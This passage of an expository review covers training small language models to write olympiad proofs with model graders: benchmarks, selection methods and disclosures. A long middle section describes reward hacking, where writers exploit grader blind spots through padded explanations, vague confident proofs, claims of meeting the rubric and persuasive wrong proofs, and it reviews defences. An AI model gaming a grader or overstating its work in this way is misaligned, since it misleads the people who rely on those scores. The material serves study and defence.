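With the strict prompt, a larger grader made little difference. On proofs closer to the training data, GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 and GPT-OSS-120B had 1.16. Adding a reference solution raised these errors to 1.26 and 1.24. The errors were calculated against marks from Gemini 3 Pro, so they measure how well a small model reproduces a large one's marks. Qu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B without reference solutions.

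Length was also a problem. After the imitation stage, the proof-writing model often produced rambling outputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and early in GRPO about 60% of its attempts exceeded the length limit. The team split its work into stretches, each ending with a summary from which the next could continue. This made individual stretches shorter and training more stable.

Gemini 3 Pro marked the final proofs. The table gives the average percentage of points:

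| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| After GRPO (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| QED-Nano with a long search | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 |

Imitation produced nearly all the improvement in single attempts on IMO-ProofBench, the 60-problem set from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. GRPO added half a point there, which is within the variation between runs, but almost 12 points on ProofBench. This may be because ProofBench uses the same style of marking scheme and prompt as the training reward, and the writer learned what scores well under that style of marking. The writer also learned some mathematics, since its accuracy on a separate set of final-answer problems rose from 57.5% to 67.5% during GRPO. A human evaluator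 on the team agreed with most of Gemini's marks in a sample of proofs.

The long search writes several proofs, combines them into new ones over several rounds and picks a winner in a knockout tournament. It used about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. DeepSeek's refinement loop raised QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench to 54.0% with 1.6 million tokens, but lowered its accuracy on final-answer problems from 66.3% to 58.3%. The loop rejects solutions that skip details, and it sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one whose argument looked more rigorous.

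### A strong reward model for a weak writer

QED-Nano's grader was larger than the writer but was not specially trained to grade. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested what such training adds. In their method, RLLM, the reward model is a language model that reasons before it scores. They sampled solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, the small model they wanted to improve, and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one right or wrong. They then trained the much larger Qwen3-32B to predict the labels of these solutions, which contained the kinds of mistakes it would have to catch, and used its scores as the reward for the small model.

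The small model then trained on 3,000 problems without reference answers. The table shows its average accuracy on five competitions, depending on which model supplied the reward:

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Best of three models that return only a number | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the one in training | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% |
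| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the small model's solutions | 43.4% |

Models that reason before scoring gave much better rewards than models that return only a number. Special training added 1.5 points and led to a better result than GPT-OSS-120B, which had supplied the labels. All the problems had final answers, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to proofs.

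A second experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues shows that training with a weaker grader can make a model worse. They trained another small model on problems whose answers are matrices, piecewise functions and similar objects, and the grader only had to decide whether two expressions were equivalent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the trained model's average score on a range of tests rose from 13.3 to 31.8. With a specialized grader of 1.5 billion parameters, it fell to 9.5. On 168 difficult comparisons, GPT-OSS-120B had matched human judgments 95% of the time and the smaller grader 83%.

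A grader's agreement with people on a selected test set is a poor guide to its value as a reward, though. A rule-based program agreed with people on only 6% of the same comparisons, but training with it raised the score to 16.3. The researchers had picked comparisons on which that program disagreed with o3, which made it look much worse than it would on ordinary answers.

### Choosing among many proofs

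Selection needs no training, and it can help a great deal when a writer is only occasionally right. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 15% with 16 attempts and 92% with 256. With 256 attempts, however, a grader that accepts 5% of invalid proofs would pass about 13 of the roughly 250 invalid ones, along with two or three valid ones.

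In the best-of-16 test, ProofGrader marked each proof separately. Another approach is to show a model two proofs and ask which is better. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) compared the two approaches. Which one did better depended on the model and the test set.

When the grader marked proofs separately, more checks per proof improved the choice up to about 32 checks, and further checks added almost nothing.

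Selection methods differ widely in how many model calls they need. Choosing among 256 proofs takes 8,192 gradings if each proof is graded 32 times, or 32,640 comparisons if every pair is compared. A knockout tournament takes only 255 comparisons, but one bad comparison can eliminate the best proof early. The NVIDIA team used a knockout to reduce the 256 proofs to 16 and then graded each of those 32 times, which takes about 750 model calls in total.

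They tried this on the polynomial problem from the 2025 USA olympiad whose marking scheme appears earlier. GPT-OSS-120B could barely solve it. The combined method picked a correct proof half the time, while a simpler selection method never did. This is only one problem, and they measured the effect of using more proofs mainly on final-answer problems, which are quicker to mark.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues also qualify ProofGrader's success with the 0–7 scale. On the same 29 problems, they found that this scale led to higher average marks than pass/fail grading but was not consistently better at finding correct proofs. Only 14 of the problems had a correct proof among the 16 candidates, so any gain on the other 15 was in partial credit.

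A grader that does well on a mixed set of proofs may still choose badly among attempts at one problem. A very simple classifier, trained on numerical summaries of the texts in the Open Proof Corpus, gave the right verdict on 75% of the test proofs without any step-by-step reasoning, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. The corpus contains many failed geometry proofs, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs often separated sections with a line of dashes. Such clues indicate a proof's subject and which model wrote it, so they don't help to choose among one model's proofs of the same problem.

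Selection is also risky when no candidate is correct. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 48 proofs for the two hardest problems of the 2025 USA olympiad. All had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five readings fixed this.

### How strict the rule for accepting a proof should be

To select proofs, NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad began with 384 candidates per problem from three versions of Nemotron: the original, one trained by imitation and one trained with DeepSeek's reward. The last two versions each checked every proof eight times, and the search stopped only when a proof received the top score in all 16 checks.

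Moshkov and colleagues tested several such rules on 300 proofs from their development problems. They counted a proof as correct if their jury of three outside models gave it 7 out of 7:

| Checkers | Rule | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reward-trained | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation-trained | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
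| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The rule used in the competition rejected four out of five correct proofs. Wrongly rejecting a proof does less harm than wrongly accepting one, because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better, while a false acceptance ends the search with an invalid proof. Allowing two dissenting checks would have raised the number of correct proofs accepted from 23 to 50, but also the number of incorrect ones from 2 to 30.

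One of the two incorrect proofs relied on a false claim of symmetry, and the jury gave it 0. It had still passed all 16 checks, as well as eight more by the original Nemotron.

Adding proofs from a differently trained model also helped more than generating more proofs with the same one. Doubling the reward-trained version's first-round proofs from 128 to 256 per problem raised the jury's total for the top-ranked proofs only from 135 to 139 points out of 210. Adding 64 proofs by the imitation-trained version instead used about as many tokens and raised the total to 159. Extra attempts by one model mostly repeat its successes and failures, while a differently trained model solves some problems that the first one can't.

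At the olympiad, the official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold. It earned full marks on four problems and 1 point on each of the other two. The system's own checks and the outside jury both put the total at about 32 because they gave too much credit on the two problems the system failed.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each earned 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that worked entirely in prose. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that the training behind such systems remained largely undisclosed. In November 2025, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues knew of no public work on training a proof writer with a language model as the reward model. DeepSeek published its method that same month, including the reward formula and grading rules, but not the training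 data. The QED-Nano team and NVIDIA have since released their models, training data and code.

Less is public about the systems with the highest scores. Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks from the official graders in 2026, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reported that the companies had not released all the details needed to compare model size, computing resources or number of attempts. An investor reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), those proofs were marked by AI agents based on Claude rather than by the olympiad's graders.

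The best result from a fully published method is NVIDIA's 30 points, compared with 42 for the two Chinese systems. Outsiders don't know how the Chinese systems were trained, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from better rewards rather than stronger models or longer searches.

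## How proof writers exploit a grader's errors

A proof writer in training can raise its scores by writing better proofs or by writing more of the kinds of proofs its grader overrates. Researchers call the second reward hacking, though it does not require intent to cheat.

### Why an average error rate can mislead

Suppose a grader gives accepted proofs a score of 1 and all others 0. It rejects 5% of correct proofs and accepts 5% of wrong proofs written in a plain style, but it accepts 60% of wrong proofs written in a confident, vague style that glosses over the difficult step. A writer that uses the plain style and is right half the time averages 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50. A writer that uses the vague style and is always wrong averages 0.60, so training favours the vague style.

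A test of the grader before the proof writer is trained could easily miss that the grader accepts too many vague proofs. Suppose it accepts 60% of wrong proofs that are vague and 5% of other wrong proofs. If only 1% of the wrong proofs are vague before training, the grader accepts 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 5.6%, of all wrong proofs. Once training has made every proof vague, the same grader accepts 60% of the wrong ones.

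The incentive to exploit the grader's errors is greatest on hard problems. A plain writer that is right with probability p earns 0.05 + 0.9p, which is more than 0.60 only if p is above 0.61. Developers deliberately train on problems that the writer often fails, so p is below 0.61 on many training problems.

By contrast, a grader that misjudged 20% of proofs regardless of style would give an average reward of 0.2 + 0.6p. Its error rate is higher, but a writer could increase the average reward only by producing correct proofs more often.

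*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model grader's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a bias that depends on the response, and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias grows during training. In the example, the bias averages +0.05 for wrong proofs written plainly and +0.60 for wrong proofs written vaguely.

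### Comparing the score with the truth

Experts would have to mark thousands of proofs at every stage of training to observe how a proof writer comes to exploit a grader's errors. Most controlled experiments therefore use simpler tasks, in which a program can calculate the true score.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used computer access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. Since there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

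Apart from small penalties, the true score is the harmonic mean of the share of named features that matter and the share of necessary features that the explanation names. If three features settle a decision and the explanation names those three and five others, the shares are 3/8 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.55. One of the faulty graders in the study checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it would give this padded explanation full marks.

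After 150 training steps with that grader, the model's explanations for new sets of rules scored 0.940 with the grader, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, the model named eight features in one case where only three mattered. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

The table compares several graders. The second column gives the chance, measured before training, that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations. Where there are two true scores, they come from separate runs:

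| Grader used in training | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 30.8% | 0.641 |
| Ignores padding | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores padding, second version | 13.2% | 0.692 |
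| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |

When graders made random errors, the true score ended about as low as when they ignored padding. The noisy graders had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, so they misread at least one in about 80% of the explanations. But they also gave low scores, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the graders that ignored padding gave nearly perfect scores.

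Arunkumar and colleagues calculate that graders that overrate responses do 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrate them, for the same amount of misranking. This excludes steps where all the explanations received the same score and the model learned nothing. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, overrating again did more damage, but the effects were much smaller. The grader that ignored padding lowered the true score by 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the team could not explain the difference.

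Using a language model as the grader did no measurable harm, and the final true score was 0.865. But the model only had to recognize which features an explanation named, which is far easier than judging a proof.

### Why the training record does not reveal the problem

A grader can accept more of a writer's proofs even as a smaller share of them is correct. Suppose the grader accepts every correct proof but also some wrong ones. At first it accepts 60% of the proofs, and a fifth of the accepted proofs are wrong, so 48% of all the proofs are correct. Later it accepts 80%, but half of the accepted proofs are wrong, so only 40% of all the proofs are correct.

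Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. If p is the share of responses that the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). It falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, wrong responses that pass earn the full reward, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. Second, a change that makes correct responses more probable than rejected ones may favour wrong responses that pass even more. In a proof, for example, a more polished layout might help a flawed argument much more than a correct one. The second effect can also work in reverse and limit errors.

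In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness improved and then declined, and when half were wrong, it declined from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect such errors from the grader's verdicts alone. Two cases can have the same grader and the same writer, with every accepted response correct in one case and some wrong in the other. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same responses, scores and updates. A program that analyses only these records must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A mathematician who reads the accepted proofs can tell the cases apart by using mathematical knowledge that the records lack.

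In the team's language-model experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The researchers first taught the model to produce a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that would pass and wrong answers that would fail. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of its answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. These figures show how bad the outcome can be, but they don't estimate what happens with proofs, because the researchers had made the grader's error easy to find and common from the start.

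### Which errors training finds

A grader may have many weaknesses that never affect training, because the writer never produces the responses that would trigger them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, account for this by measuring a pattern's exposure, which is the share of the writer's responses that show the pattern multiplied by the share of those responses that the grader accepts. If a writer produces 256 responses per training step, 2% show one pattern and the grader accepts 60% of those, the pattern is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A second pattern that the grader accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.5% of responses, is rewarded about 1.2 times. Training should therefore exploit the first pattern before the second.

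To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. Language models graded each response by comparing it with the correct answer. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless responses, such as empty responses and unsupported claims to be correct. Some graders accepted these surprisingly often.

The researchers had to plant these responses in the model's earlier training because the model had previously produced only 19 of them in 174,760 attempts. Three runs without planted responses showed no exploitation. At least one worthless pattern spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

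A more accurate grader was sometimes easier to exploit. One grader scored 0.979 on an accuracy test and another scored 0.933, but in training on hard problems, the proof writer exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate grader accepted two of the planted patterns much more often. An accuracy test on ordinary responses does not measure this weakness, because those responses rarely contain the patterns.

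Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, in 12 of 21 runs with planted responses, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. In GRPO, a reward counts for more when the other attempts in the group have failed. A worthless response that the grader accepted therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Proof writers are unlikely to submit empty responses, but the calculation applies to any fault that a writer produces and a grader overlooks. Some of these faults occur without being planted. In tests by Kong and colleagues, unjustified leaps and false claims were among the errors that GPT-5.5 most often missed in model-written proofs, so these faults may have a high exposure from the start of training.

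### Revising a proof until its grader accepts it

A writer can also exploit a grader without any training. When a model revises a proof until a grader accepts it, as in DeepSeek's search, each revision tends to remove the faults the grader can detect and leave the others. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the result a "cognitive well", a wrong proof that both the writer and its grader consider essentially correct. Their evidence comes from prose proofs of olympiad problems.

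Dang and colleagues cite an earlier test, on 30 hard problems, of a system that grades its own proofs. For 28 of the problems, the system produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times, but a separate grader with a reference solution judged most of these proofs completely wrong. Dang and colleagues got a less alarming result when they ran the system themselves. It finished 15 problems, and a separate automatic grader with reference solutions gave full marks to 14 of the proofs and 0 to the other. However, they could afford only a few runs, and the separate grader may have missed some errors.

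The proof that scored 0 contained an open admission that the solution was incomplete, along with two partial results. In 20 new readings, the system's grader accepted it six times. After the researchers deleted the admission, the grader rejected it all 20 times. The admission had apparently led the grader to check whether the partial results were true and overlook that they did not solve the problem. An admission of incompleteness can therefore mislead a grader, as a confident tone can.

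To separate persuasive wrong proofs from correct ones, Dang and colleagues test the claims a proof depends on outside the proof. Fresh copies of the model try to prove each claim and its negation. For example, the invalid proof about √2 uses the false rule that n divides a whenever it divides a², and a single counterexample would prove the rule's negation. The writer receives the results and can repair or abandon the argument in its next attempt.

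The team tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 hard problems of IMO-ProofBench. The full system earned 55% of the points. Without the separate testing of claims, it earned 34.3%, even though it was allowed as much computing on each problem as the full system used on its hardest one. In one example, the internal grader gave a completely wrong proof 6 out of 7, and the system made no further progress.

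The researchers' explanation is that a persuasive proof impairs the model's judgment of the claims inside it, but their direct test provides only weak evidence for this. They had the model try to settle 73 claims twice, first in isolation and then with earlier attempts at the full problem in the prompt. It settled 30 in isolation and 25 with the attempts. The researchers emphasize that 20 of the 30 claims settled in isolation were not settled with the attempts, but the figures also imply that 15 claims were settled only with the attempts. The difference between 20 and 15 could easily be chance, so testing claims separately may help for other reasons, such as forcing the writer to state precisely what it has left unproved.

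The study also found that the grader that agrees most with experts may not be the best one to revise against. The team's strict grader put 28.1% of a set of marked proofs in the right class. Giving it three attempted solutions from the system raised this to 49.8%, but also raised its false acceptance rate from 17.2% to 26.9%. The system worked better when the grader was not given these attempts.

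### Evidence from trained proof writers

There is much less published evidence of reward hacking in training on prose proofs. Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator from their team look for it in a sample of QED-Nano's proofs. The evaluator found no clear evidence of hacking and described the proofs as well structured, explicit and easy to follow. Before training, the model's proofs had often contained circular reasoning and other obvious flaws.

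The automatic grader gave one proof, for Problem 2 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a much higher mark than the evaluator did. The proof relied on a long calculation with an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team did not regard this as hacking because other models often tried similar calculations. But a grader that overrates long calculations could reinforce them in training whether or not the writer already tended to use them.

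This result is reassuring about one training run, but it doesn't rule out hacking, because the evaluator compared the proofs with Gemini 3 Pro's marks rather than with the marks of the grader that supplied the reward.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) found a clearer problem in written answers to other kinds of question. As training went on, the model increasingly asserted that its answers met the marking scheme, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the question asked for. The researchers selected answers with such assertions and had a model re-mark them, with instructions to give no credit for the assertions alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. These were the most suspicious answers, so scores across all the answers were probably less inflated. A proof writer could do the same thing by claiming to have established a lemma without proving it.

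### Defences

The simplest precaution is to mark the finished proofs with a grader that was not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training grader with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. The panel gives credit only when all three agree. Both use the same marking scheme, so a widening gap between their scores suggests that the writer is exploiting errors specific to the training grader. However, a fault in the scheme would mislead both, as would an error that all the models tend to overlook. In NVIDIA's olympiad system, for example, the outside jury overestimated the final result by about as much as the system's own checks did.

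Expert marks do not have this weakness, and a small number of them can reveal a large problem. If 5% of the accepted proofs are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain two or three wrong ones on average. If training has raised the rate to 20%, the sample will contain about ten. The sample has to come from the current writer's accepted proofs, because the grader may be less reliable on them than it was on earlier proofs.

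Correct labels used in training can also prevent hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising, and its reasoning became formulaic and detached from the problems. Giving the grader the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues checked some or all of the accepted answers and added an update that made the wrong ones less probable. They adjusted the update to avoid slowing the growth in acceptance, which shifted probability from wrong answers to correct ones. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

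Proofs would probably need more checking than these tasks did. The wrong digit sequences mostly shared a single fault, so correcting some of them also discouraged the rest. Errors in proofs are more varied, and the experts who label them sometimes make mistakes or disagree.

Checking the errors that a grader reports, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does, gives little protection against reward hacking, because a grader that accepts a wrong proof has usually reported no serious error to check. A trained grader can also exploit the check. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a grader earned more reward for matching more of the criticisms that people had made, and it learned to produce far too many criticisms. After the researchers changed the measure, the grader began to repeat identical criticisms.

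Retraining the grader on proofs that fooled it can remove a known weakness, but the writer may then find another. Lyu and colleagues tested a simple version of this fix by blocking one worthless pattern with a fixed rule. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had spread first, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. Developers would therefore have to repeat the retraining as the writer changes, using labels that do not depend on the old grader's judgment.

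Another defence is to limit how far training moves the writer from its starting point. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model graded answers to school mathematics problems. Without a limit, the grader's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. Two kinds of limit greatly reduced this problem. But a limit based only on the writer and the grader's verdicts cannot distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one that passes, so it may also slow the learning of correct proofs. QED-Nano's training did not use the more common limit, a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities.

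Developers can also train a model without using a grader's scores as rewards. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, had one model write solutions to olympiad problems while another compared them with reference solutions and supplied hints when the first got stuck. Only solutions that passed five separate checks entered the training data, and a smaller model then learned to imitate them. Wrong proofs can still pass the checks, but the smaller model receives no reward for producing more of them. On 45 olympiad problems, the smaller model averaged 1.15 out of 7, compared with 0.97 for a copy trained on solutions written without hints.

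## Why mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid

Developers use expert marks to find out what a grader gets wrong, but two experts sometimes give the same proof different marks. They may disagree for several reasons, which proofs that √2 is irrational can illustrate:

- One reader overlooks an error. She passes the version that relies on the false rule that n divides a whenever it divides a², while another reader notices that the rule is false.
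- The readers differ on how much a proof may leave out. Both know that a is even if a² is even, but only one of them wants the text to explain why.
- They differ on whether a method counts as proof at all. A writer derives the result from a drawing of overlapping squares, and only one reader accepts drawings as proof.
- They agree that the proof is valid but not on how good it is. One finds the complete version elegant, and the other finds it dull.

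A reader who overlooked a false rule in a proof will normally change her verdict once someone shows her a counterexample. In other disagreements, both readers may understand every line, so rereading the proof doesn't help. When they differ over a gap or a method, the proof contains a disputed step, meaning one that some qualified mathematicians accept and others reject after reading it carefully.

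### Overlooked errors

Even the best mathematicians overlook errors, sometimes for years. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) collects famous cases. Two are flawed proofs of the four-colour theorem, under which any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published one in 1879 and Peter Tait another in 1880, and each stood for 11 years before anyone noticed the error. Henri Poincaré won a prize, judged by three leading mathematicians, for a paper on the motion of three bodies under gravity. Its error came to light only because Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor preparing the paper for print, asked about passages he could not follow. More recently, a referee found a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles needed more than a year and a former student's help to repair it.

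Poincaré and Wiles both accepted that their critics were right. This suggests that we can roughly tell an overlooked error from a difference in standards by showing the objection to readers who accepted the proof and seeing whether they change their minds.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a single argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When those who had accepted it were shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, they usually kept their verdict.

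Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians today have no single standard of validity. People are often reluctant to reverse a judgment they have just made, which may partly explain why the disagreement persisted. But those who accepted the argument were less confident than those who rejected it, so they should have been fairly easy to persuade if they had merely overlooked something. The study used only one argument, so it shows that such a split can occur over elementary mathematics, but not how often.

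Differences in training may explain why applied mathematicians were more willing to accept the argument. For example, applied mathematicians often differentiate an infinite series term by term. This fails for some series, so a pure mathematician may want to see the conditions for doing it checked, while an applied mathematician may assume that the functions in use satisfy them.

### How much a proof may leave out

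Nearly every informal proof has gaps, and most are harmless. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) follows the philosopher Don Fallis in distinguishing gaps by their origin. Sometimes the proof's author has worked out a step and omits it because readers can supply it. Sometimes the author has never fully checked the step. Sometimes the conclusion does not follow in the way the author had in mind, which is always a mistake. All of these can look the same on the page, so a reader has to judge whether the intended audience could fill the gap.

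Mathematicians' judgments of whether a proof is valid depend partly on who wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university about short proofs in elementary number theory and trigonometry. One proof showed that if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then n ends in 0, 4 or 6. Another showed that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no primes among them. Each proof had a complete version and an incomplete one that omitted details, such as what a new variable stood for.

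The mathematicians first read the incomplete versions as proofs a colleague had presented in a lecture, and generally approved of them. The interviewers then presented the same texts as a student's work, and most became more critical. One mathematician explained that she assumes a colleague's proof is correct before reading it. Another thought a gap in a textbook can be good because it makes students think, and admitted that she occasionally tells her own students, "I can do that, but you can't."

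The participants also disagreed with each other about the same student's work. One gap was the step from "n² is even" to "n is even", which Hardy and Wright also leave out. One participant said that the gap "does not bother me at all", because nobody would write the rest of the proof without understanding that step. Another wanted students in an introductory proof course to write out even the easiest steps, but she accepted serious gaps in a more advanced course if the student had the right idea. Three of the nine participants marked homework more strictly than exams.

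The study was small, and every participant read the proofs first as a colleague's work and then as a student's. Some may have become more critical because they were rereading the text, or because the interviewers asked for a mark out of ten only the second time. But the participants' explanations suggest that the supposed author affected their judgments.

Davies and colleagues report that *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found mathematicians less tolerant of gaps in a proof that has to establish a new result than in one written for enjoyment in an expository journal. Mathematicians also consider whether the intended readers could fill the gaps.

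Telling graders who the intended reader is, as *QEDBENCH* does with its expert and course standards, should therefore remove some disagreement, but probably not all of it. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (Moore, 2016), four professors marked seven proofs by undergraduates out of 10. On at least four of the seven, the highest and lowest marks differed by 3 points or more, which corresponds to about 2 points on the olympiad scale. Yet the professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding matter most in a proof, and they gave little weight to notation, layout and grammar.

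The marks differed because the professors had to judge how serious each error was and what the student had been thinking. A missing justification might mean the student found the step obvious or had not noticed that it needed one. Someone who marks the student's understanding will treat these cases differently, so their marks can differ from those of someone who marks only the text.

### Which methods count as proof

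In their main test, Weber and Czocher asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the ordinary arguments were valid, but they disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They considered both unusual, knew many colleagues might judge them differently, and thought their own verdict depended on context. In the calculus study, by contrast, participants mostly stood by their verdicts when they learned of an objection.

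The best-known dispute about computer-assisted proofs concerns the four-colour theorem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave the first correct proof, which needed a computer to check 1,834 arrangements of regions. As Brent explains, the proof was controversial at first because nobody could feasibly check these cases by hand. Appel and Haken corrected some minor errors in 1989, but the controversy was not about those errors. A mathematician could believe the theorem and still deny that an argument no person could follow was a proof.

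Mathematicians can disagree about the rules of logic. One example is a short proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. The proof starts from the number √2^√2. If it is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, then a = √2^√2 and b = √2 work, because aᵇ = (√2)² = 2. Almost all mathematicians accept this argument. Intuitionists, who think an existence proof has to show how to find the object, reject it because it doesn't establish which of the two pairs works.

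Both sides can accept the claim itself. Taking a = √2 and b = log₂ 9 gives aᵇ = 3, and an intuitionist can accept that proof. So two mathematicians can believe the same theorem, fully understand the same argument for it, and still disagree about whether the argument is valid. Disputes about logic rarely affect everyday work, though. Aberdein notes that they belong to the foundations of mathematics, which most mathematicians seldom deal with.

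### Agreement on validity, disagreement on quality

*Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) studied judgments of quality by asking 112 mathematicians, from doctoral students to professors, to describe a proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem states that if finitely many points in a plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them.

The proof starts with a line through at least two of the points and another of the points not on that line, chosen so that the distance between them is as small as possible. If the line contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the spot nearest the chosen point. One of those two would then be closer to the line through the other and the chosen point, which contradicts the choice. The proof comes from a collection of especially beautiful proofs, whose editors call it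 "simply the best".

Participants rated how well 20 adjectives described the proof. The researchers combined the ratings into scores from 4 to 20 for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and usefulness. The aesthetics score, for example, combined the ratings for "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". Although the editors greatly admired the proof, 60.4% of participants scored it below the midpoint for aesthetics and only 31.5% above.

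The participants fell into three groups. The largest, 51 people, found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and simple. Another 25 found it useful and simple but neither beautiful nor precise, and the remaining 36 gave it low scores on everything. Neither research area nor career stage clearly predicted these opinions, although the study included too few applied mathematicians to rule out a moderate difference.

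Mathematicians who rate a proof's quality differently may be disagreeing about gaps as well as taste, even when none of them doubts the theorem. In this study, the precision score included the adjective "rigorous", and more than half of the participants belonged to groups that gave low precision scores. Some of them may have thought the published proof left out too much, because it takes one inequality from a figure without deriving it.

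A grader can ignore beauty when deciding only whether a proof is valid. If the grade also rewards insight or elegance, a second expert may not agree with it, as the IMProofBench results for mathematical insight suggest.

### Whether a disputed step has a correct grade

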